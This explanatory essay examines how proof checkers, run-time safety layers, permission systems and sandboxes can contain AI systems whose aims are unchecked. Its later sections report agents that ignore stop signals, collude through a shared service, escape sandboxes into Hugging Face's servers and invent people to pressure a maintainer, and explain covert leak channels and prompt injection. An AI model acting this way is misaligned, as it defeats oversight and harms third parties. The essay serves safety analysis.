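The result depends on Lean's kernel, not on people reading the 13 million lines, which hardly anybody will do. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as a program with the minimum machinery needed to build expressions in Lean's logic and check them. Lean translates each proof into one of these expressions, whether a person or a machine wrote it, and the kernel checks that the expression obeys the logic's rules.

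In Lean, a proof of "A and B" is a pair (a, b), where a proves A and b proves B. A proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a rule that turns any such pair into a proof of "B and A". The rule "return (b, a)" works, and the kernel accepts it after checking that b proves B and a proves A. The kernel would reject "return (a, b)", because that pair has a proof of A where a proof of B is needed. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem consists of a huge number of steps that the kernel checks in the same mechanical way.

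The kernel checks only the expression, so the aims of whoever wrote it don't affect the result. If the kernel is correct, it will reject a falsehood whether a system submits it deliberately or by mistake. On the last day of the Fermat run, one Claude agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample before any agent had written a proof that relied on the lemma. If they had all missed the counterexample, they would have wasted some time, but they couldn't have proved the lemma.

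The assembled proof also had to be checked as a whole, because the platform checked theorems one at a time, assuming that any theorems they relied on were true. It could accept a proof of A that used B and a proof of B that used A. So when the platform marked the final theorem "Proved", a Claude agent told the team that an independent recheck of the whole tree was still pending, including a search for circular reasoning.

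### What a person still has to check

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. Lean's kernel checks only whether the proof is valid. The meaning of Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to check because the statement fits on one line, and Anthropic confirmed by computer that the statement matches the version in Mathlib. The Navier–Stokes statement needs a more careful reading. The official prize problem has four alternatives, (A) to (D), and OpenAI proved (C) and (D), which allow an outside force to push the fluid. Someone who thought the theorem was about a fluid with no outside force would draw a false conclusion, even though the proof is valid.

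Formal statements of famous problems have been wrong before. In January 2026, a user on Lean Zulip (2026), a forum for Lean users, looked up the formal Navier–Stokes statement behind a claimed proof and judged it wrong. Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a collection of such statements, warns that a two-dimensional toy model can satisfy one of its existence statements from quantum physics. A proof of that statement could pass every check without solving the real problem. This is the problem of validity again. A commenter on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) thought a miscoded statement was more likely to cause trouble than a bug in Lean.

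Letting the system fill in part of the statement is riskier still. Reservoir's *Comparator*, the guide to Lean's official tool for judging untrusted proofs, gives the example of a challenge to provide a statement equivalent to some conjecture, where the hoped-for answer is "true" or "false". The system can instead return the conjecture itself, which is trivial to prove equivalent to itself.

A person must also check the axioms, the claims that a proof assumes without proving them. Lean has three standard axioms, but an author can add others, and a proof establishes its theorem only if the axioms it uses are true. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a bogus proof that displayed Lean's usual check marks because of a flaw outside the kernel. Listing the proof's axioms revealed an extra one.

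Lean's guide classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. For high-risk cases it recommends a tool called Comparator. A person writes the statement in a trusted file, and Comparator confirms that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel's check. Comparator builds the proof inside a sandbox, because a Lean file can run arbitrary code while it is being processed. So even when a proof can be checked mechanically, people who don't trust its author need some control over what it does to their computer.

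### Faults in the checker

The kernel is a program too, and it has had bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The official kernel accepted the invalid proof because it lacked a necessary check. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan isolated and reported the fault three days later, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within about an hour. A week-old version of nanoda, a separately written kernel, had also accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug, which its developers had since fixed. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that Comparator gave no protection. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) lists fixes for further kernel flaws, at least one of which an OpenAI researcher had found with the company's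 internal models.

None of this is a reason to doubt the two theorems. Fermat's Last Theorem was already known to be true, and its Lean proof also passed two external checkers. The files in OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* use a newer version of Lean than those releases, and come with instructions for rechecking them in Comparator. But the episodes do show that a prover's aims are irrelevant only while the kernel has no fault that the prover can find, and provers are getting better at finding faults. Relying on the kernel is still defensible because it is small. Programmers can write several independent versions and compare them, or try to verify the kernel itself. *Lean4Lean* (2024) did this in part and uncovered a soundness bug. Nobody can yet do anything comparable for a large language model.

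### Tasks without an exact checker

Most work can't be checked by a small trusted program, as a formal proof can. People can redo the sums and look up the facts in a report on whether a town should build a flood wall, but no procedure can certify its advice. Software falls in between. A test can establish that a program starts, but how good the program is depends on what people want from it. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) stressed the importance of independent evaluation for claims about what AI agents have built.

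Developers can also use an exact checker to train a model on vast numbers of problems, because a computer can mark the answers. If that makes models better at checkable tasks than at open-ended ones, answer checking works best where models are already most dependable, and people have to rely on trust or their own judgement where models are weaker.

### What a correct answer leaves out

Even a perfect checker leaves the system free to choose among acceptable answers. If a delivery firm accepts any route that takes under two hours, its planning system could pick one of those routes for reasons of its own. A checker also can't make the system answer. If no answer comes, checking can't reveal whether the system failed to find one or withheld it.

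A correct answer also doesn't show how the system got it. The Lean files for Navier–Stokes can't establish where the ideas came from, which became disputed because Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on closely related problems. OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's unpublished work, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. The proof would also look the same if the agents had deleted files or broken into another computer while working on it, and other agents have left their test environments while looking for answers. OpenAI kept its 10,000 agents isolated and monitored throughout, even though it could check the proof without trusting any of them.

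## Can a simple, trusted safety layer control a component nobody has verified?

A wrong proof does no harm before anyone checks it, but a steering command takes effect at once, so it has to be checked quickly and in advance. Aerospace engineers do this with a method called run-time assurance. An unverified controller proposes each action, and a small checker predicts whether the system could still recover afterwards. If it couldn't, a trusted backup controller takes over.

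### Sha's Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha set out a well-known version, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Sha later explained the principle with a sorting program in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program always sorts correctly but cannot verify a faster one. They can still use the faster one if a small verified component lets it rearrange the items, but not add, delete or change any, and then checks in a single pass that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead. The output is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand takes the place of the fast program.

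Steering commands are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha's checker instead evaluates the state that the command would lead to. It rejects any command that might make the system unstable and accepts the rest without confirming that they are correct. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has complex normal flight software and a simpler backup. The backup uses control laws that Boeing first developed for the 747 and that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal software should keep the 777 within the range of conditions that the older laws can handle.

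Two sets of states make this precise. The safe set contains every state that breaks no rule at that moment. The recoverable set contains every state from which the backup can keep the system inside the safe set from then on. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, illustrate the difference with a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, so it is in the safe set, but no amount of braking will save it. (They call the two sets the "constraint set" and the "safe set", so their "safe set" is the recoverable set here.)

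Let x be the current state, u the proposed action, F(x, u) the predicted next state and R the recoverable set. The switching rule is:

- If F(x, u) is in R, carry out u.
- Otherwise, carry out the backup's action.

A system that starts in R never leaves it. An approved action leads to another state in R. The backup's action does too, because R contains only states from which the backup can stay safe indefinitely. As with the gate on spending, this holds whatever the unverified controller proposes, but here it assumes that F predicts correctly.

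### When a vehicle has to brake

Take a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The backup brakes at b = 5 m/s². From speed v it needs v²/2b to stop, which is 400/10 = 40 m. If the brakes take half a second to respond, the vehicle covers another 10 m before it starts to slow down. The backup must therefore take over at a distance of:

20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 50 m

The checker has to trigger the backup before the vehicle passes that point. If the checker runs ten times a second, the vehicle moves 2 m between checks. At 51 m, another tenth of a second at the same speed would put the vehicle at 49 m, which is too close, so the backup has to act at 51 m.

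The calculation also assumes that the vehicle doesn't speed up during the half-second. If the unverified controller keeps accelerating at 3 m/s² until the brakes respond, the vehicle reaches 21.5 m/s and needs nearly 57 m in all to stop. A designer who knows nothing about the controller has to allow for the worst it could do in that time. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) criticises existing methods of designing backups for ignoring the deadline by which a correction has to happen.

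An error in the braking estimate is more serious. The table shows what happens if the designer assumes braking of 5 m/s² and sets the backup to take over at 50 m, but the road is more slippery than expected.

| Actual braking | Distance needed | Speed on reaching the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 50 m | 0 |
| 4 m/s² | 60 m | 8.9 m/s |
| 2.5 m/s² | 90 m | 14.1 m/s |

If braking is only a fifth weaker than expected, the vehicle hits the obstacle at almost half its original speed. The checker gives no warning, because every state it approved was recoverable according to its model. Hobbs and colleagues state that a significant gap between model and reality invalidates the guarantee. Designers can instead plan for a range of braking strengths, but the backup then takes over earlier than it needs to in good conditions. A backup that assumes braking of 2.5 m/s² takes over 90 m from the obstacle,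 and on a dry road it stops the vehicle 40 m short.

So the trusted base includes a claim about the road as well as the checker and the backup. Sha lists three more things to verify: that faults in the unverified component can't corrupt the safety layer, that the backup runs on time, and that it works correctly despite all the faults the designers have allowed for. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this work doesn't grow with the controller's complexity and that engineers don't have to repeat it when they change the controller. They add that the method is no substitute for some confidence in the controller.

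### Ground collision avoidance

The best field evidence comes from fighter aircraft, where the unverified component is the pilot. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths occur when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in 2014.

Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, the system keeps calculating the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity), and compares that path with the highest ground ahead. As long as the path clears the ground, the pilot can fly freely. When the path is about to no longer clear it, the system carries out the manoeuvre and then hands back control. Engineers therefore need only a simulation of the backup manoeuvre from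 the aircraft's current state, not a formula for the recoverable set. Hobbs and colleagues warn that these forecasts can become less accurate the further ahead they run.

Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that F-16s had already carried six different manual warning systems and that the accident rate per flight hour hadn't changed. A warning can't help an unconscious pilot, and the systems often went off so early that pilots ignored them or turned them off. Auto GCAS therefore waits to act until a pilot would have only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left to react. Pilots in tests didn't want to go below about 1.5 seconds, so it rarely gets in their way. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* lists the design priorities in order as do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Putting collision prevention last makes sense because the system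 can't prevent collisions if pilots disable it for getting in their way.

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed "two recover" three times. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

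Shapiro reports 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, they would put the failure rate below about 0.2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft in service, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Counts of saves don't give a success rate, because they leave out crashes the system should have prevented but didn't. The laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes. The US Navy plans to fit the system to its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week (2026).

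### Learned controllers

Unlike a trained human pilot, a reinforcement learning program improves by trial and error, so its early actions can be close to random. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018) put a safety layer, called a shield, around such a program while it was still learning. Engineers supply a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. An algorithm treats the two as a game in which the environment always makes the worst possible move, and finds the states from which the shield can still ensure the rule is never broken. Those states are the recoverable set. The shield then either offers the learner only safe actions or replaces any unsafe action it chooses. If the model allows for everything the environment can do, the learner can't break the rule even on its first attempt.

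That condition is demanding, and ruling out every risk can leave a learner with very few permitted actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) describes a shield with a weaker guarantee, which blocks an action only if it is much riskier than the safest one available.

Learned controllers have also flown a real fighter, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test autonomous software. DefenseScoop (2024) reported 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base, and the AI agents fought mock dogfights against human-piloted F-16s. An official on a related project told the Air Force Research Laboratory that the aircraft's "safety trip system" let engineers update an agent and fly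 it again within hours. This speed is the practical benefit that Hobbs and colleagues describe, since fully verifying each new version would have taken far longer.

The flights don't show how much of the safety came from the layer. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said in a video that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight (Breaking Defense, 2024). But the team had also written safety algorithms for the AI pilot itself, and human pilots on board could take over. Two later projects tested such a layer more directly. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* describes flights in September 2024 in which a mathematically designed layer on the X-62A passed all 14 test points, including one in which a pilot deliberately pushed against the safety limits. A human flew the aircraft throughout. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024)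 describes a similar layer around a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but it was tested only in simulation, and its designers had to tune its parameters to keep the aircraft within its limits.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the hazards of letting a neural network fly one aircraft in formation with another. The safety layer has to prevent the two from colliding, a task that is manageable partly because people have removed most of the other hazards beforehand. A fixed band of altitudes rules out hitting the ground, the aircraft fly only in clear weather, and engineers plan and simulate every scenario in advance. A safety pilot also stays ready to take control. Newer tests still include a human fallback. The first F-16 with DARPA's VENOM autonomy kit made its maiden flight in July 2026, and D'Urso (2026) reports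 in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* that its pilot can switch between human and AI control.

### Permissions for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts through tools, such as a program that sends email, and ordinary software can stop a tool from running whatever the model outputs. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a permission system built on this principle at Google DeepMind and other institutions. CaMeL protects against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email.

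Suppose a user asks an agent to send the minutes of a meeting to a client, at the address in the client's latest email. CaMeL divides the work as follows:

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the address and sends the minutes.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may see it.
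4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks those labels against a security policy and refuses if the policy forbids the action.

An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never reads the email. It might still make the second model return a stranger's address. But the interpreter records that the address came from an email, so the policy can forbid sending the minutes there or require the user's approval.

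On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that face such attacks, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks with its security guarantee in force, while an undefended system completed 84 per cent. Losing seven percentage points seems reasonable for an office assistant with access to private files, but some of the lost tasks are important. For example, if a user asks the agent to do whatever an email requests, the first model can't write the program without knowing what the email contains.

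CaMeL also doesn't guarantee that the agent as a whole is safe. Its guarantee holds even if the second model is completely unreliable, but the first model still chooses the steps. If the first model had aims of its own, it could write any program that the policy permitted. The policy doesn't cover whether what the models write is true, so a misleading web page can still produce a misleading summary.

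### Instructions to stop

CaMeL's restrictions hold because the interpreter enforces them. Developers can also write restrictions into the agent's instructions, but results from ControlBench, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, suggest that this works badly. ControlBench has 900 tasks, 150 in each of six high-risk categories, such as evading compliance rules or gathering information about internal systems. Each task gives the agent an objective and a control condition, which may be a stop signal, a limit on permissions or a safety rule. The agent fails if it makes material progress towards the forbidden result despite that condition. Another language model judges the full record, so an agent that ends with a refusal still fails if it has already taken a dangerous step.

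Li and colleagues tested agents that ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. With no added safeguards, the agents failed to yield in 63 per cent of tasks. The rate fell to 58 per cent with publicly available safety add-ons and to 59 per cent with a system that automatically selected relevant safety instructions. For tasks that involved gathering internal information, it was at least 90 per cent in all three settings.

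Li and colleagues report that the clearest failures came when a control had to persist over many steps, including after a stop signal. Agents often acknowledged a restriction and then looked for another way to reach the same goal, as if the restriction were a preference expressed in conversation. The benchmark doesn't give separate failure rates for stop signals or policy conflicts.

The tasks behind the 63 per cent came from prompts designed to get past safeguards, so the figure is not an estimate for everyday use. Even the small improvements are uncertain. The unprotected agents had 900 seconds and up to eight retries for each task, while the protected agents had 600 seconds and up to five retries, which may have given them fewer chances to fail. The automatically selected safeguards were sentences inserted into a file that the agent read at the start, so in the notation of the control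 claim they were part of S, the system, and not of W, the layer around it. The result is good evidence against relying on an agent to restrain itself, but it is little evidence about a layer that blocks tool calls, which Li and colleagues recommend.

### Work without a safe set

Even an enforced layer needs a statement of what to enforce. The braking checker needs only two numbers about the vehicle, distance and speed. But if a company asks an agent to sort out its problems with suppliers, the relevant state includes files, contracts and what the suppliers now believe, and nobody can write down which combinations are acceptable. Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that AI alignment needs the mathematics of control theory, but accepts that the internal states of learned models have very many dimensions and are only partly observable. Prediction is also a problem, because no equation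 gives a supplier's reaction to a blunt email the way physics gives a car's stopping distance.

The safety layer may also lack a safe fallback. A car can stop, and Hobbs and colleagues note that an aircraft can circle and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. An agent can do nothing, which is often safe, as when it doesn't send an email that might offend someone. But suppose the agent is moving a database to a new server and has begun deleting the old copy before the new one is complete. Whether stopping or continuing would lose more data depends on details that a simple checker may not have. Unlike with sorting, there is also no slow, trusted program that could finish the job. The fallback is usually a person, who may need an hour to work out what the agent was doing.

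Fallbacks can also conflict. The Auto GCAS pull-up could carry an aircraft into the path of another, according to Air Force Magazine, so engineers who wanted to combine it with a system for avoiding other aircraft had to decide which command should take priority. An agent may have to protect private data, keep a service running and obey a stop command at once, and the safest action for one of these can be wrong for another.

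Engineers can sometimes create a recoverable set by changing how the agent does the work. If a separate program lets the agent delete the old database only after confirming that the new copy is complete, stopping the agent at any earlier point loses no data. A bank can hold an agent's payments for a day so that somebody has time to cancel them. These arrangements work for the parts of a job that people can undo, but not for bad advice that somebody has already acted on.

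Sha's requirement that the unverified component cannot corrupt the safety layer is also harder to meet for an AI agent. A flight controller only proposes commands, but an agent that runs its own programs may be able to tamper with the checker unless something isolates it.

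## Does a sandbox hold a system whose aims nobody has checked?

A sandbox is meant to isolate an agent from its checker and from everything else it might damage. If the sandbox holds, nobody needs to know what the agent is trying to do. The idea is much older than AI agents, because people have long had to run programs whose authors they had no reason to trust.

### What isolation has to block

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives private data to a service, a program owned by someone else. Engineers already knew fairly well how to stop such a program from reading or changing data without permission. The service could still harm the customer in two ways, by doing its job badly or by leaking the data to its owner. Bad work shows up as wrong output, but a leak usually leaves no sign. Confinement means running the service so that it can pass information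 only to the customer. Lampson points out that this is a constraint people impose on a program when they run it, not a property of the program, so in principle they can confine any program, whatever its author intended.

The service could leak the data by saving it in a file for its owner or sending a message. It could also use channels that nobody designed for communication. If the owner gets a copy of the bill, the service can encode data in the price. A bill with 16 possible prices carries four bits, because 2⁴ = 16, so a 128-bit cryptographic key would take 32 bills. The service can also make the whole computer run slightly faster or slower, and another program on the same machine can read the changes as a signal.

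Such a signal can get through however faint it is, as long as the effect isn't zero. Suppose the receiver reads each signal correctly only 51 per cent of the time. Information theory gives the most that one signal can then carry:

1 + 0.51 log₂ 0.51 + 0.49 log₂ 0.49 ≈ 0.00029 bits

At 100 signals a second, sending the 128-bit key would take at least about 74 minutes. A program that runs overnight has plenty of time for that.

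Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would block all of these leaks. Lampson called this total isolation and rejected it as impractical, since even reading a file involves the supervisor, the program that runs the machine. The workable rule lets a confined program call only programs that are also confined or that the customer trusts. Any shared service that the confined program can reach, and that can reach the outside, is then a possible way out, and it belongs to the trusted base whether or not anyone has checked it. The designer has to find every channel through it, and Lampson doubted that there was a rigorous way to do this for a system of even moderate complexity.

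Lampson was concerned with information getting out, while the developer of an AI agent also wants a sandbox to stop actions, such as changing files on somebody else's computer. The leaks he described also need an accomplice outside to receive them, and an agent may not have one. But both kinds of confinement leave open the channel that the program is supposed to use, so a sandbox can't stop a person from acting on bad advice in the agent's answers.

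### A helicopter under attack

The best evidence that a sandbox can hold an untrusted program comes from DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein et al., 2018) describes. In 2013 a DARPA red team of professional hackers broke into Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, an autonomous helicopter, and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. In February 2017 a rebuilt version flew near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board, while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attack compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew safely and the pilot never touched the controls.

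Nobody had verified the camera software. The mission computer originally ran one large program on the Linux operating system. Boeing's engineers first moved all of it into a virtual machine (a software imitation of a computer) on top of seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Klein and colleagues note that this step adds no security by itself. The engineers then made the system more secure by splitting the software into partitions, allowing only the few channels between them that the work required, and rewriting critical parts such as the code that authenticates commands from the ground. They left the camera software in a virtual machine with ordinary Linux, which everyone expected to have flaws.

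The red team had all the code and documentation, and the programme gave it full administrator rights inside the camera's virtual machine, as though an attack there had already succeeded. It still couldn't reach the other partitions. The worst it could do was send false data to the component that manages the mission, which checks that data before using it.

### What the seL4 proofs cover

The red team's failure is evidence about one red team. The proofs about seL4 cover every program that could run in a partition. The kernel has about 10,000 lines of code in the language C, and Klein and colleagues describe four main results, all with proofs that a computer has checked:

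- Functional correctness: the C code behaves only as the kernel's formal specification allows.
- Authority confinement: no component ever gains more authority than the access policy gives it.
- Integrity: whatever a component does, it cannot modify data that the policy doesn't allow it to modify.
- Confidentiality: in a suitably configured system, no component can learn about another without permission.

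For one family of processors, the proofs extend from the C code to the binary code that the machine actually runs.

The integrity theorem has the same form as the control claim. Let P be a program in the camera's partition, and let d be an item of data that the policy doesn't let that partition modify. The theorem then states:

For every P and every such d, no step of P changes d.

The theorem therefore applies to a faulty camera driver and to the cleverest program the red team could write, and it would also apply to an AI agent. Skill can help an attacker only to find a place where the theorem's assumptions are false or the theorem doesn't apply.

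Heiser (2019), in *Making the (Software) TCB Trustworthy*, lists three such places: nobody had yet verified how the kernel starts up, the proofs treated caches and memory-management hardware only abstractly, and they did not rule out timing channels. A program using a timing channel leaks information by changing the computer's speed. Timing channels are less serious for a helicopter than for a bank, because a leak alone can't steer the aircraft. But if the key that authenticates commands leaked, an attacker might be able to forge commands.

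The proofs also do not cover the whole helicopter. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the partitions and the safety of the whole system was an informal argument. Some components outside the camera's partition also had no proof. One was the networking component, which was ordinary C code, but the design allowed for its failure. Because the traffic was encrypted, an attacker who took over that component could corrupt messages but could not forge an authorised command. The networking code was therefore not part of the trusted base for preventing forged commands.

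Klein and colleagues say the method works when the arrangement of components is enough to enforce the property people want. They expect it to help less if the arrangement changes while the system runs, or if safety depends on many trusted components or very large ones. An AI agent that installs software and uses a dozen online services comes close to that description.

### The Hugging Face incident

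In July 2026 several of OpenAI's models escaped their sandboxes during tests of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the sandboxes were isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carried out the agents' actions. Most agents were supposed to have no contact with each other, and for some tasks OpenAI also turned off internet access. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them get packages from an internal service instead of contacting public sources directly.

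OpenAI states that it had "tested and validated" the sandbox. But the sandbox would hold only if the shared service did nothing except supply packages. The service had flaws that nobody knew about, and the agents found them. The dates below come from OpenAI and its technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a message for other agents on the shared service |
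| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service without permission |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents makes the service fail, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests after making repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
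| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity and connects it with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were involved |

The repairs in early July fixed the flaws that OpenAI had found, but the agents found a different one about a day later.

OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the attack involved about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. That failure rate is not very reassuring, because a failed attempt barely sets an agent back and the attack needed only a few successes.

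Nobody had told the agents to leave the sandbox. They were looking for answers to the test, and some of its tasks may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Through these discussions, the agents also served as the accomplices that Lampson's leaks require. An agent in one sandbox could leave a message on the shared service, and an agent in another could read it, so a discovery by one soon became available to many.

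OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal research model behind most of the activity, and locked away its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. It also removed the package service from its research sandboxes. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and on 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Its new network controls are supposed to keep agents off the internet even if they compromise one supporting service. Some staff had seen signs of the activity as early as May, but it continued until 19 July, which raises a question about monitoring.

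### A hundredfold drop in attempts

After the incident, OpenAI tested how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on the same hacking tasks. The models in the incident had run with only light instructions. OpenAI reports that running a model with the software and standing instructions used for its public products could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. Li and colleagues found a far smaller effect when they added safety instructions to agents, although the two tests used different models and measured different things. OpenAI calls its experiments preliminary, and the drop may not have been the same for every model or task.

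The change affected what the model tried to do. It didn't make the sandbox any stronger, and even a rare attempt becomes likely over enough runs. Suppose that one run in ten leads to an attempt to break out under light instructions, and that the production setup reduces this to one in a thousand. Over 1,000 independent runs, the chance of at least one attempt is still:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

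If agents can share what they find, one success may be enough.

To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers have to remove many of the protections that would restrain it in ordinary use. During those tests, the developer depends more heavily on the sandbox to contain the model.

### Internet access that the testers had switched on

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that agents in its own hacking exercise had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, across 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI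 found no evidence of real-world harm.

The behaviour occurred in ten of the 122 runs, or about 8 per cent, but it was much more common in one model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 showed it in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol showed it in one of 35, and the other five models never did. These rates are hard to apply elsewhere, because later agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind, and because a faulty prompt in some runs made it appear to the agent that no permitted solution existed.

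AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. The virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break through, so this was not another escape, even though AISI mentions it alongside incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also reports that the agents did not break out.

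The incident therefore gives no evidence about how strong AISI's isolation was, but it does show a limit on what strong isolation can achieve. Even if a formal proof had correctly shown that the virtual machines isolated the agents perfectly from AISI's systems, all 19 actions would still have been possible. The agents had permission to use the internet, and the specification put too few limits on how they used it. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access each time, and it is building finer controls on where agents can connect.

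### When a stronger model arrives

Even if a sandbox holds in every test, those tests may be weak evidence that it will hold the next model. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network for testing hacking ability. The range has stronger security controls than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

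The conditions favoured the models. Their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Attacking a company network also differs from escaping a sandbox, since the aim is to get further in, not to get out. But both tasks require an agent to find weaknesses that nobody pointed out and use them to reach machines it wasn't meant to control.

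Suppose an engineer had judged a network safe because GPT-5.6 Sol failed to break into it in 12 independent attempts. Those failures would put that model's success rate below about 22 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, but they would not limit the success rate of a different model.

A small improvement in a model can also make a large difference to the result. An attack may need many steps in a row, and a failure at any of them may end it. If there are 20 steps and the model succeeds at each 85 per cent of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 4 per cent of the time (0.85²⁰). At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds about 82 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰). *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 85 per cent at finding and exploiting flaws and GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 per cent. Those tasks weren't steps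 in AISI's range, so greater reliability at each step is only a possible explanation for the jump.

Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with AISI's result for the same model, but the two organisations may well have meant different things by "hardened", and AISI's setup error may have helped the model. Irregular's finding is some evidence that good enough isolation can still hold against current models. But a network's designers can't know that their isolation is good enough just because an earlier model failed to get through it.

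### Why one sandbox held and the other failed

A proof like the one the helicopter's engineers had probably wouldn't have prevented the July incident. Their partitions held, whereas OpenAI's sandbox, which had been tested but not proved secure, failed. But even if OpenAI had run every sandbox on seL4, the access policy would have had to let the agents communicate with the package service, because they needed software packages. The agents could then have exploited the flaws in that service even though the integrity theorem was true. A verified kernel might have prevented another failure, on 9 July, when agents gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. But OpenAI reports that its network controls still blocked the internet at that point, until an agent got past them through the shared service.

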